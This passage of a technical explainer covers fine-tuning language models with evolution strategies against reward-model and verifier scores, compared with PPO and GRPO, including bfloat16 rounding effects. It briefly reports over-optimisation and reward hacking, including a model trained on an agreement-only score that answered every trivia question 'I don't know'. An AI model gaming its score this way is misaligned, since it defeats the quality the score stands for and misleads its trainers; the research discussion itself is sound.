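# Evolution strategies for optimising reward-model and verifier scores of language-model outputs

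## Scores for model outputs and the usual way of training on them

Evolution strategies (ES) are a family of optimisation methods that improve a set of numbers by trial. They repeatedly add random noise to the numbers, measure how well each noisy version does, and move the numbers towards the versions that did well. The founding works, by Rechenberg and Schwefel, date from the 1970s. When ES is used to fine-tune a large language model, the numbers are the model's billions of weights, which determine what text it produces, and the measure is a score that a separate program or model gives that text. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evolution Strategies at Scale* that ES can handle this many weights at once, contrary to what most researchers had long assumed.

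A language model takes a prompt, assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), draws one, and repeats until the output is complete. Fine-tuning starts from a base model, which has already had general training, and adjusts its weights. Researchers call the model being trained the policy, a term from reinforcement learning, when they treat it as a probability distribution over outputs given a prompt. The usual way to fine-tune a policy on scores is the policy gradient, and ES was applied to this task later. Understanding how the two methods compare requires knowing where the scores come from.

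### Reward models

Nobody has a formula for helpfulness or tact, but people can say which of two answers they prefer. A reward model turns such choices into a number. The standard construction, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out in detail, starts from a language model and adds a small linear layer that reads the model's internal state at the last token of an answer and outputs a single score, *r*. The training data are triples: a prompt, the answer an annotator chose, and the answer the annotator rejected. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, connects scores to choices:

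$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Suppose the reward model scores two answers to the same prompt 2.0 and 0.5. The gap of 1.5 implies a probability of about 0.82 that a person prefers the first answer. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the annotator's choice. If the annotator chose the first answer, the loss is 0.20 and the update widens the gap a little. If the annotator chose the second, the loss is 1.70 and the update narrows the gap, with a gradient with respect to the gap about four and a half times as large.

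Adding 100 to both scores would change none of this, because the formula uses only the difference between them. A score of 2.0 therefore means nothing by itself. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that developers should judge a reward model by its accuracy on pairs held out from training, its calibration and the behaviour it leads to, and should not read its raw output as an absolute utility. Both answers in a training pair respond to the same prompt, so the loss never compares scores across prompts, and a score of 2.0 for a poem and 1.0 for an answer to a tax question do not show that the poem is better.

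A single score per output also cannot represent every pattern of preference. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) gives the example of cycles. If people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, no three scores can match all three preferences. When the preferences are equally strong, the best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three outputs the same score, which wrongly predicts no preference between any two of them.

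### Verifiers

When an answer is either right or wrong, a verifier can replace the reward model. The simplest kind checks the final answer to a mathematics problem against a reference answer. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) defines the score as 1 if the two are equivalent and 0 otherwise. For code, the verifier runs the program against unit tests, each of which feeds it an input and compares the output with the expected one. For instruction following, a script can check whether an answer stays under a word limit, contains a required phrase or uses the requested format.

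Some verifiers are themselves language models. In LLM-as-a-judge, a model receives a question, one or more answers and grading instructions. Lambert reproduces the prompt from the chat benchmark MT-Bench, which asks for a short comparison and then a verdict for answer A, answer B or a tie. It also tells the judge not to let the order of the answers, their length or the assistants' names influence the verdict. Such a verdict ranks two answers, but training usually needs a score for each. Generative reward models provide one by writing a critique and then a score. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) trained both conventional and generative reward models, but could not get the generative ones to work from an ordinary 70-billion-parameter chat model and succeeded only after switching to a model that already reasoned before answering. According to Lambert, generative reward models still tend to perform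 worse than conventional ones on reward-model benchmarks.

Reward models and verifiers overlap. An outcome reward model learns from solutions labelled correct or incorrect and predicts, at every token, the probability that the solution will end in the right answer. A process reward model grades each step of the reasoning. Both check correctness as a verifier does, but they make the kinds of errors that learned models make.

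Each of these scores is a proxy score, the number that training raises. The true objective is the quality that number stands for. An exact-answer check passes a solution that reaches the right number through a bad argument. Unit tests pass code that breaks on inputs the tests don't cover. A reward model is trained only on certain people's choices between certain answers. Over-optimisation is training that keeps raising the proxy score after the true objective has stopped improving.

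### Policy gradients, PPO and GRPO

Given a scorer, the aim is to find weights θ for which the policy's outputs score well on average. One cannot simply differentiate the score with respect to the weights, since the output is a string of discrete tokens drawn at random and the scorer may be a script. Policy-gradient methods get round this with an identity from calculus, the log-derivative trick:

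$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] = \mathbb{E}\big[\, r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\big]$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y* is an output sampled from the policy, and π_θ(*y* | *x*) is the probability the policy gives to that output. The right-hand side contains no derivative of the scorer, only the derivative of the log-probability of *y*, which can be computed by backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing derivatives through a neural network. Training therefore consists of sampling outputs, scoring them, and adjusting θ in the direction that makes high-scoring outputs more probable.

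The log-probability of an output is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, and the simplest version multiplies every term by the same score. If a lucky guess in the last line earns a high score, training also raises the probability of the muddled lines before it. The gradient estimate is also noisy, because a training batch holds few samples and sampled outputs vary widely. Practitioners reduce the noise by subtracting a baseline, which is an estimate of the expected score on that prompt. This leaves the average gradient unchanged as long as the baseline does not depend on the output. The score minus the baseline is called the advantage, and it is positive for outputs that score better than expected and negative for those that score worse.

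Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the basis of most early work after ChatGPT, estimates its baseline with a second network, the value model, which predicts the eventual score from each token onwards. PPO also limits how far one batch of samples can move the policy. For each token, it computes the ratio of the token's probability under the current weights to its probability under the weights that generated it. If a token had probability 0.10 and belongs to a better-than-expected output, updates with the common clipping range of 0.2 raise its probability until it reaches 0.12, where its gradient drops to zero. If the same token had a negative advantage, the cut-off would be 0.08. Clipping only blocks further movement in the direction the advantage favours; if the token's probability has moved the opposite way, the full gradient still applies.

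The value model is typically about as large as the policy and has to learn alongside it. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) to get rid of it. GRPO samples a group of *G* outputs for the same prompt, scores them all, and uses the group itself as the baseline:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s_r}$$

Here r_i is the score of output *i*, r̄ is the mean of the group's scores and s_r is their standard deviation. Every token in output *i* gets the same advantage, and the update keeps PPO's clipping. With four responses the arithmetic is easy to follow.

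| Source and scores of the four responses | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier: 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.43 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| Verifier: 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | +1, +1, −1, −1 |
| Verifier: 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Reward model: 2.1, 2.0, 2.0, 1.9 | 2.0 | 0.07 | +1.41, 0, 0, −1.41 |

A lone correct answer gets a large advantage. When all four responses are right, or all are wrong, the group provides no information about what to change. According to Lambert, many teams therefore keep only the training problems that the starting model solves between 20% and 80% of the time. Implementations also add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero in such groups. In the last row, dividing by the standard deviation turns a difference of a tenth of a point, which may be only reward-model error, into a larger advantage than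 a correct answer gets in the second row. A variant called Dr. GRPO omits this division.

Subtracting the group mean suits reward models in one respect, as *DeepSeekMath* notes. Reward models learn from comparisons between answers to the same question, and GRPO compares only such answers, so any offset specific to the prompt cancels. The DeepSeek team sampled 64 outputs per question, scored them with a learned reward model, and raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the MATH benchmark from 46.8% to 51.7%. Because they made only one update per batch of samples, every probability ratio should have stayed at 1 and clipping should have had no effect; a penalty kept the model near its starting point.

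### The KL penalty

The penalty uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution lies from another:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)}$$

The divergence is zero when the policy and the base model give every output the same probability. Its value also depends on the order of the two distributions in the formula. For example, a base model might have only two possible outputs, a sensible one with probability 99% and a string of gibberish with probability 1%. If fine-tuning moves the policy to 50% each, the divergence is 1.61, but with the distributions swapped it would be 0.64. In the order shown, the divergence is large when the policy puts probability on text that the base model would hardly ever write, which is where a reward model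 has had the least training data.

Trainers can't sum over all possible texts, so they estimate the divergence from sampled outputs by comparing the log-probabilities the two models give to the same tokens. They then maximise the average score minus β times the divergence, where a larger β penalises moving away from the base model more heavily. PPO implementations usually subtract the penalty from the score token by token, while GRPO puts it in the loss as a separate term. *DeepSeekMath* set β to 0.04.

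The penalised problem has an exact solution. The optimal policy gives each output its base-model probability multiplied by e^(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. If two outputs are equally likely under the base model and their scores differ by 1, the optimal policy favours the higher-scoring one by 2.7 to 1 at β = 1 and by about 22,000 to 1 at β = 0.1. When β is that small, a small error in the score can make the policy almost certain to choose the worse of two outputs.

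Many recent recipes for mathematical reasoning omit the penalty. *AgentMath* (2025) drops it to encourage exploration, and Lambert connects the wider trend to longer training runs and to verifiable scores being harder to over-optimise than reward-model scores. A policy can safely change more during training when the score is better.

### What evolution strategies search

ES fine-tuning uses the same scorer, which stays frozen, but updates the policy's weights from the scores differently. It searches over the policy's weight vector θ. In the method of Qiu and colleagues, each iteration makes a number of copies of the policy, adds different random noise to each copy's weights, has every copy answer the prompts, and shifts θ towards the noise whose copies scored well. The method doesn't compute derivatives of log-probabilities, so it needs no backpropagation. Each copy decodes greedily, always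 taking its most probable token, so it gives only one answer to each prompt, whereas GRPO samples a group of answers from a single model.

*ESSA* (Korotyshova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025) adjusts only a few thousand numbers inside a small add-on to the model, instead of searching over every weight. Its experiments use scorers from policy-gradient work without changing them: answer checks on the mathematics sets GSM8K and MATH500, rules for the instruction-following benchmark IFEval, and two off-the-shelf reward models for helpfulness and safety.

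Several other practices combine evolution or selection with scores and are easy to confuse with ES fine-tuning. Choosing the best of *n* samples uses a scorer to pick among finished outputs and leaves the weights unchanged. Prompt evolution mutates the instructions given to a fixed model. Other work evolves programs or other candidates, using a language model as the mutation operator that proposes changes to them. Training the reward model changes the scorer, which ES fine-tuning keeps fixed. *DeepSeekMath* describes an iterative version of GRPO that retrains its reward model on fresh outputs as the policy improves, but this retraining is an addition to policy optimisation and is not part of ES.

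PPO, GRPO and ES can thus all start from the same base model and optimise the same score, but ES does so by perturbing weights instead of sampling tokens. Qiu and colleagues claim that the resulting models differ, and that ES is less likely than the other two to exploit a badly specified score.

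## How evolution strategies turn scores into weight changes

F(θ) is the average score that a model with weights θ gets on a batch of prompts. If the model decodes greedily, F is piecewise constant. A tiny change to the weights rarely changes which token is most probable, so the text and its score usually stay the same. A larger change can flip a token, which can alter the rest of the answer and make the score jump. The gradient of F is therefore zero almost everywhere, so it doesn't show which way to change the weights.

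### The smoothed objective

ES climbs a smoothed objective instead, which is the average of F over noisy copies of the weights:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)}\big[F(\theta + \sigma\varepsilon)\big]$$

Here ε is a list of independent draws from the standard normal distribution, one for each weight, and the noise scale σ sets the size of the noise. Suppose a model has a single weight and scores 0 when that weight is below 0.020 and 1 when it is above. If the weight is 0.0190 and σ = 0.001, about 16% of noisy copies have a weight above 0.020 and score 1, so J is about 0.16. If the weight is 0.0191, J is about 0.18. J therefore slopes upward at 0.0190, although F is flat there.

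To find the gradient of J, call the noisy weights *w* = θ + σε. They follow a Gaussian distribution centred on θ, and the average becomes an integral over *w*:

$$J(\theta) = \int F(w)\, p_\theta(w)\, dw, \qquad p_\theta(w) \propto \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert w-\theta\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

In this form θ appears only in the density p_θ and no longer inside F, so differentiating J does not require differentiating the score. The log-derivative trick, which also underlies the policy gradient, replaces the derivative of the density with the density times the derivative of its logarithm:

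$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \int F(w)\, p_\theta(w)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(w)\, dw$$

The logarithm of a Gaussian density is a quadratic, and its derivative with respect to θ is (*w* − θ)/σ², which equals ε/σ. Substituting this gives

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \frac{1}{\sigma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[F(\theta + \sigma\varepsilon)\,\varepsilon\big]$$

ES applies the trick to a Gaussian that the experimenter chose, whereas policy-gradient methods apply it to the policy's distribution over text. The derivative in ES is the noise divided by σ, so computing it requires no backpropagation.

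The noise averages to zero, so adding a constant to every score leaves the gradient unchanged, and only the correlation between noise and score matters. σ also affects what J measures. If σ is very small, every copy writes the same text and earns the same score, while a very large σ breaks most copies. Qiu and colleagues claim that ES resists reward hacking, which they attribute partly to averaging the score over noisy copies.

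### One iteration of the algorithm

No program can average over all possible noise, so ES estimates the gradient from a population of N noisy copies. Xu, Miikkulainen and Qiu (2026), in *Quantized Evolution Strategies*, write the standard estimate as

$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{N\sigma}\sum_{n=1}^{N} F_n\,\varepsilon_n$$

where F_n is the score of the copy that received noise ε_n. The algorithm that Qiu and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026 builds on this estimate. One iteration runs as follows.

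1. The program draws N random seeds and shares them out among parallel processes that all hold the same weights θ. A seed is an integer that fixes everything a random number generator will produce.
2. For each seed, a process resets its generator and goes through the model layer by layer. It draws noise of the layer's shape and adds σ times that noise to the layer's weights in place.
3. The perturbed model answers every prompt greedily, and the scorer's results give the member's score, R_n.
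4. The process resets the generator to the same seed, draws the same noise again and subtracts it to restore θ.
5. When all N scores are in, the program converts each one to a z-score, Z_n, by subtracting the population's mean score and dividing by its standard deviation.
6. The main process regenerates the noise once more and adds (α/N)Z_nε_n to the weights, seed by seed and layer by layer. The other processes then take over the new weights.

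The whole update is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} Z_n\,\varepsilon_n$$

The factor 1/σ has disappeared because Qiu and colleagues absorb it into the step size α.

Storing seeds instead of the noise itself saves memory. For a model with 7 billion weights at two bytes each, one member's noise would take 14 gigabytes, and the noise for thirty members would take 420 gigabytes. A seed takes a few bytes, and because the noise can be regenerated layer by layer, a process only has to hold the model and one layer's noise at a time. Seeds also reduce the data sent between machines. Any machine that has the old weights, the seeds and the scores can compute the new weights, so machines don't need to send each other gradients.

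Qiu and colleagues report that, unlike the pseudocode, the implementation resets the generator to the member's seed at every layer, which leaves the noise partly correlated across layers. Taken literally, this description would mean that any two weight matrices of the same shape receive identical noise and therefore identical updates, whereas the derivation above assumes independent noise for every weight. In preliminary experiments, they found no significant difference in performance between this scheme and fully independent noise.

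Greedy decoding prevents one member from scoring higher just because it sampled better tokens, so when two members answer the same prompts, their scores can differ only because their weights differ. The batch of prompts may still, by chance, not represent the task.

The z-score formula is GRPO's advantage formula, applied to whole models' scores on a batch instead of the scores of several answers to one prompt. Subtracting the mean only multiplies the expected update by 1 − 1/N, a reduction of about 3% for thirty members, because each member's own score is part of that mean. Dividing by the standard deviation matters more because it makes the size of the update independent of the spread of the scores. *ESSAM* (2026), which describes the same basic loop, adds a small constant to the denominator, as GRPO implementations do.

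In the Countdown puzzle, the model must combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. Qiu and colleagues used N = 30, σ = 0.001 and α = 0.0005 for every model they trained on it. This α includes the factor 1/σ, and writing that factor separately gives a learning rate of 0.0000005. Each of the 30 members answered all 200 training problems, so each iteration scored 6,000 answers and the 500 iterations scored 3 million. Using few members with many answers each is typical in this line of work. According to *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025), recent ES studies of reasoning use on the order of a hundred perturbations per update and collect hundreds of answers from each to keep the GPUs busy.

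### A worked update

Suppose the population has four members, with the same σ and α as in Countdown, and they score 0.50, 0.60, 0.40 and 0.50. The mean score is 0.50 and the standard deviation is 0.071. The table shows what happens to one weight, which starts at 0.0200, using made-up noise values.

| Member | Score | z-score | Noise ε on this weight | Value in the noisy copy | Contribution to the update |
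|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 | +0.3 | 0.0203 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.60 | +1.41 | +1.2 | 0.0212 | +0.00021 |
| 3 | 0.40 | −1.41 | −0.4 | 0.0196 | +0.00007 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0 | −0.9 | 0.0191 | 0 |

The weight rises by 0.00028, to 0.02028. The best-scoring member had a higher value for this weight and the worst-scoring member had a lower one, so both raise it. Members 1 and 4 take as much compute to score as the others but affect the update only through the mean and standard deviation of the scores.

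Every other weight moves by the same rule, with the same four z-scores and its own noise. If a second weight received noise of +0.5 in member 2 and +0.8 in member 3, it would fall by 0.00005. Either weight may have had no effect on the scores. Each member provides only one score for updating billions of weights, so most of the movement in one iteration is random. ES relies on the random parts cancelling over many iterations while the useful part accumulates.

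As with GRPO, dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small differences: scores of 0.500, 0.501, 0.499 and 0.500 would produce exactly the same update.

### Earlier versions and what they added

Rechenberg and Schwefel designed the original ES for numerical optimisation problems with far fewer unknowns than a language model has weights. CMA-ES, which Hansen and Ostermeier published in 2001, adapts the shape of the noise by learning which numbers should vary together. It needs a covariance matrix with an entry for every pair of numbers, or about 10¹⁸ entries for a billion weights. Natural evolution strategies, introduced by Wierstra and colleagues in 2008, treat the search as gradient ascent on the expected score under a noise distribution, as the derivation above does. In 2017 Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI fixed the shape of the noise and trained deep networks for control tasks and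 games, with performance comparable to reinforcement learning.

According to Qiu and colleagues, these and other implementations from around 2017 used populations of 10,000 or more on networks with at most a few million weights. A 2019 analysis by Vemula and colleagues suggested that larger networks would be difficult, because the complexity of searching over weights grows with the square of their number. Applications to language models mostly tuned few weights. One group tuned the 325 weights of a final layer, and another tuned an adapter with up to 1,600. In 2025 Qiu and colleagues tuned billions of weights with a population of only 30. They have no firm explanation for why so few members suffice, but they suggest that fine-tuning a large model may involve only a small number of dimensions, as earlier work on intrinsic dimensionality had proposed.

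Qiu and colleagues left out several refinements that Salimans and colleagues had used, in order to test the plain method.

**Mirrored sampling** scores each noise vector twice, once added to the weights and once subtracted, and moves the weights according to the difference. Suppose that adding or subtracting a noise vector ε lowers the score from 0.50 to 0.40. Plain ES tests only one of these directions, gives it a negative z-score and steps the opposite way, which is just as bad. With a mirrored pair, the two contributions cancel, but thirty evaluations cover only fifteen independent directions.

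Rank shaping replaces scores with their order in the population. In the four-member example, one version would give the best member a weight of +0.5, the worst −0.5 and the tied pair 0. If the best score were 0.95 instead of 0.60, its z-score would rise from 1.41 to 1.70 and the tied members would drop to −0.41, but the rank weights would not change. This keeps one extreme score from dominating the update, but it also discards the information that a member did far better than the rest.

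The Adam optimiser keeps running averages of each weight's past updates and of their squares, and uses them to smooth the direction and adapt the step for each weight. ES is attractive because it needs little more memory than inference, but in 32-bit precision these averages would add 56 gigabytes for a 7-billion-weight model. Adapting the step for each weight might also achieve little. ES updates are mostly noise, and the noise has the same scale on every weight, so the averages of the squares would be nearly equal across weights. The smoothing over time could still be useful.

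### MeZO and the two-point estimate

Two years before the work of Qiu and colleagues, Malladi and colleagues had already fine-tuned large language models by perturbing all their weights. Their method, MeZO, descends from a 1992 technique for stochastic approximation. It draws one noise vector, measures the loss L on labelled examples on either side of the current weights, and steps according to the difference:

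$$g = \frac{L(\theta + \sigma\varepsilon) - L(\theta - \sigma\varepsilon)}{2\sigma}, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\, g\, \varepsilon$$

Here η is the learning rate, and the sign is negative because MeZO minimises a loss while ES maximises a score. Apart from that sign, the update is the same as ES with a single mirrored pair and no z-scoring. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* likewise describes the underlying estimator as an ES-inspired method with one perturbation direction and two evaluations per update.

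MeZO scales each step by the raw difference between two losses, so a direction that barely changes the loss produces little movement. Z-scoring would remove this scaling, because the z-scores of two unequal numbers are always +1 and −1. A direction that changed the loss by 0.0005 would then produce as large a step as one that changed it by 0.5. *FZOO* (2025) lies between these two approaches. It evaluates N seeded perturbations, subtracts the unperturbed model's loss from each result and divides by the standard deviation of the losses.

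The larger practical difference is the training signal. MeZO's experiments used supervised fine-tuning, where the loss is typically the cross-entropy, the negative log-probability the model gives to the correct text. Almost any change to the weights shifts this loss a little, but a verifier's score for a greedily decoded answer often does not change at all. Cho and Han observe in *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* that ES succeeds with N = 1 when the score is based on cross-entropy, but often needs about 30 members when the score is only right or wrong. They attribute most of this gap to how the score is designed and normalised. MeZO's success with one direction therefore does not show that one direction would be enough for a verifier.

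### When rounding swallows the update

So far the arithmetic has assumed that a weight can take any value. Language models commonly store their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only eight significant binary digits. Gao and Gao (2026), in *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates*, give the distance between neighbouring bfloat16 numbers near a weight *w* as

$$u(w) = 2^{\lfloor \log_2 |w| \rfloor - 7}$$

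For a weight of 0.02, the gap between representable numbers is 0.00012. Ordinary rounding gives the nearest one, so adding less than half the gap, 0.00006, leaves the weight unchanged.

ES updates are about this size. The squares of the z-scores sum to N, so the sum of Z_nε_n over the population is typically about √N in size, and multiplying by α/N gives a typical change of α/√N per weight. With the Countdown settings, that is 0.00009. If the program adds the whole update at once, roughly half of all updates to a weight of 0.02 are too small to change it, and most of the others move it by one full gap.

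The algorithm adds the update seed by seed to save memory, which makes this worse because each contribution is only about α/N, or 0.000017. The table gives the approximate share of additions that bfloat16 would discard for weights of three sizes, assuming roughly normal z-scores.

| Weight | Gap between neighbours | Lost if the update is added whole | Lost if added seed by seed |
|---|---|---|---|
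| 0.002 | 0.000015 | 7% | 56% |
| 0.02 | 0.00012 | 50% | 99% |
| 0.1 | 0.00049 | 99% | nearly all |

Rounding affects the exploration noise much less. With σ = 0.001, a typical perturbation moves a weight of 0.02 by about eight gaps between representable values. The population members would therefore differ as intended and earn different scores, but rounding would discard most of the resulting updates to the larger weights.

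It is unclear whether this happened in the Countdown runs, because Qiu and colleagues do not report the number format of their weights. They do report that after training, the distribution of weight changes deviated from a random walk mainly around zero, and they suspect precision problems there. Updates lost to rounding could cause this by leaving too many weights unchanged. Any such losses did not prevent the models from learning the task.

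Direct evidence that rounding does harm comes from gradient training. Singh (2026), in *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates*, fine-tuned robot-control models with weights held in bfloat16 and found that rounding erased at least 79% of the updates to those weights at every check. For one model at a low learning rate, keeping the trainable weights in 32-bit precision raised task success from 5.1% to 80.9%. The training loss fell in both cases, so it did not reveal the problem. Singh used the AdamW optimiser, so the effect may differ in size with ES, but the rounding rule is the same.

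The standard remedy, which Singh tested, is to keep a 32-bit master copy of the weights, add the updates to it, and round only the copy that generates text. In 32-bit precision, the gap between neighbouring values near 0.02 is about two billionths. The master copy takes 28 gigabytes for a 7-billion-weight model, though with ES only the main process would need one. The text-generating copy can still lag behind the master. In Gao and Gao's policy-gradient runs on a model with 1.7 billion weights, fewer than 1% of the weights in the text-generating copy changed at each step, and that copy trailed the master by 50 to 150 steps. ES updates at the Countdown settings are much closer in size to the gap in the rounded copy, so for a weight of 0.02, accumulated updates should change the rounded value within a few iterations.

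Stochastic rounding needs no master copy. It rounds up or down at random, with probabilities that make the result correct on average. A contribution of 0.000017 to a weight of 0.02 would move the weight to the next representable value about one time in seven and leave it unchanged otherwise. This preserves small contributions on average but makes the update noisier. An improvement that takes fewer resources is to sum all the seeds' contributions to a layer in 32-bit precision and add the total once, which changes the results in the last column of the table to those in the column before it.

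Another remedy, error feedback, adds what rounding discarded to the next update. Xu and colleagues, a group that overlaps with Qiu's, built this into ES for models whose weights are 4-bit or 8-bit integers, where the problem is far more severe because a weight can only move by whole steps. Storing the leftover fractions could take more memory than the compressed model itself, so their method reconstructs them by replaying the seeds and scores of roughly the last 50 iterations. Leftovers are multiplied by a factor such as 0.9 each iteration, so ignoring older ones loses less than 1% of the total. On Countdown, the method raised the accuracy of a 4-bit model with 3 billion weights from 2.8% to 31.9%, compared with 14.3% for an earlier method, QuZO, which relies on stochastic rounding. The two methods also differ in other ways, so the gap can't be attributed to error feedback alone. Xu and colleagues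 did not test bfloat16 weights.

Rounding also affects the restoration step, where the program subtracts the noise it added. For a weight of 0.02, the subtraction normally restores the old value, because the first rounding is off by at most half the gap between adjacent bfloat16 numbers and the second rounding removes that error. Smaller weights may not be restored exactly. If noise lifts a weight from 0.0001 to 0.0014, the sum lands in a range where bfloat16 numbers are 0.0000076 apart, and it can be off by half of that. The error remains after the subtraction and can be as much as 4% of the weight. If one process evaluates all thirty members, thirty such errors of random sign would add up to about 0.00001 per iteration. That is well below a typical update of 0.00009, but it changes the weights in a way that doesn't depend on the scores.

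*ZOCheck* (2026) reports the same effect when recovering interrupted MeZO runs. MeZO adds the noise, subtracts it twice and adds it back, which would cancel in exact arithmetic. But the computer rounds after each operation, so the weights may not return exactly to their starting values. A recovery program can therefore rebuild a run exactly from a log of seeds and loss differences only if it repeats every perturbation and restoration in the original order. Restoring the weights from an unmodified copy avoids the error, but the copy takes up another 14 gigabytes for each process that holds a 7-billion-weight model.

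## Weight noise and token noise compared

Side by side, the ES gradient and the policy gradient differ in what they average over:

$$\text{ES:}\;\; \frac{1}{\sigma}\,\mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon}\big[F(\theta+\sigma\varepsilon)\,\varepsilon\big] \qquad\qquad \text{policy gradient:}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\big]$$

Each formula multiplies a score by a vector that depends on a random draw. In ES, the draw is the weight noise ε, which is fixed before the member processes its first prompt, and greedy decoding then determines every token. In the policy gradient, the weights are not perturbed and the model samples each token separately. If a member answers 200 problems with 500 tokens each, all 100,000 tokens depend on one noise vector, whereas a policy that samples the same amount of text makes 100,000 draws.

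The policy gradient raises the average score of outputs sampled from one model, while ES raises the average score of greedy outputs from many slightly perturbed copies of the model. Suppose a model gives the right one-token answer with probability 40% and each of two wrong answers with probability 30%. Its sampled outputs score 0.4 on average, but its greedy output scores 1. A benchmark that uses greedy decoding is therefore closer to the ES objective, though the difference shrinks as training makes the policy nearly deterministic.

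### Output length and number of weights

For a single output, ∇log π(y) is a sum with one term per token. Given the tokens before it, each term averages to zero, so terms from different tokens are uncorrelated and their expected squared lengths add. If the tokens contribute about equally and the score depends little on any one of them, a 1,000-token answer gives a gradient estimate with ten times the variance of a 100-token answer. The ES estimate from a single member is Fε/σ. Its expected squared length is roughly proportional to the number of weights and does not depend directly on the length of the answer.

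Vemula and colleagues (2019) compared their quadratic growth rate for weight search with a rate for searching over actions, which for a language model are tokens. According to Qiu and colleagues' summary, the complexity of action search grows with the square of the action dimension and the fourth power of the horizon, the number of steps before the score arrives. Doubling the number of weights would multiply the complexity of weight search by 4, and doubling the answer length would multiply the complexity of token search by 16. Growth rates omit constants, so they aren't enough to work out how long an answer has to be before ES is the better choice. The rate for ES also depends on the total number of weights, even if few of them affect the score.

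Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, give a more detailed account of why the number of weights may matter less than it seems. They work out the ES update for a score that changes linearly with the weights, plus some noise that has nothing to do with the weights. Call *s* the share of the variation in members' scores that the slope accounts for. One update then moves the weights along the slope by α√s on average, with a random spread of α√((1+*s*)/N) in the same direction. The ratio of the two is

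$$\sqrt{\frac{N s}{1+s}}$$

With N = 30 and *s* = 0.5, the ratio is about 3.2. With *s* = 0.01 it is only 0.55, but if the slope stays the same for 100 iterations it rises to 5.5, because consistent steps add up faster than random ones. The number of weights, *d*, does not appear in this ratio. It does appear in the share of the squared movement that lies along the slope:

$$\frac{1+(N+1)s}{d+(N+1)s}$$

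For *s* = 0.5 and the 4 billion weights of the main model in the experiments, this is about four billionths. Almost all of the movement is random. ES can still learn as long as the random part does not change the score, but that part may affect abilities the score does not measure.

Real scores are not linear. Random movement lowers a score in directions where the score curves downwards. This curvature also reduces *s*, because it adds variation to members' scores that carries no information about the slope. How hard the problem is for ES therefore depends on how many directions the score is sensitive to, which may be far fewer than the number of weights. Policy-gradient noise is less likely to be harmless, because a step along ∇log π(y) changes the probability of *y* by construction, whether or not the score was warranted.

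Qiu and colleagues suggest that ES should gain an advantage as models grow. They argue that the policy gradient's signal weakens relative to its noise as outputs lengthen and policies become more certain of their next token, and that larger models have more jagged scores, which weight noise smooths. They note that this explanation still lacks direct evidence. A very certain policy also hinders ES, because greedy decoding changes only when the noise changes the model's top-ranked token, which takes more noise when the model is confident.

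### Credit for tokens and credit for weights

An answer to a reasoning problem gets its score at the end. GRPO spreads the credit evenly over the tokens, while PPO divides it using its value model. ES doesn't divide the credit among tokens, because it assigns the score to the noise vector used to generate the whole answer. Qiu and colleagues give this as one reason ES suits tasks where only the outcome is scored, and they cite work that found token-level credit hard to assign and possibly unhelpful.

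But ES has the corresponding problem with weights. For each sampled output, backpropagation computes how every weight affects that output's probability, whereas ES uses only the members' scores. In each iteration of the Countdown runs, ES averages 6,000 scores into 30 numbers. GRPO with 30 samples for each of the same 200 problems also scores 6,000 answers, but it computes an advantage for each answer and multiplies that answer's gradient by it. Suppose the noise makes one member better at problems that need division and worse at problems that need subtraction. If the two effects cancel, that member's average doesn't change and ES can't use either effect. GRPO would separately raise the probability of the good answers and lower that of the bad ones.

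### Scores that depend on several outputs

Because ES needs only one number per member, that number can depend on all the member's answers together. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (Park, Meyerson and colleagues, 2026) uses this to train models to recognise whether they know a fact. Each member receives a trivia question and, in a separate context, is asked whether it knows the answer. The joint score is 2 for a correct answer with a "yes", 1 for any "no", and 0 for a wrong answer with a "yes". The score rewards correctness because a model could otherwise make its two answers agree by getting every question wrong and always saying it doesn't know. When the group scored agreement alone under the same training conditions, ES produced such a model, which answered every trivia question with "I don't know".

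Park and colleagues chose ES because, they argue, backpropagation cannot compute gradients across separate inference passes. This is true of ordinary supervised fine-tuning, where the loss belongs to one text and an answer sampled earlier can only serve as a fixed label. It is not true of policy gradients. Treat the two outputs as a single sample. The model produces them independently, so the probability of the pair is the product of the two probabilities, and its logarithm is a sum:

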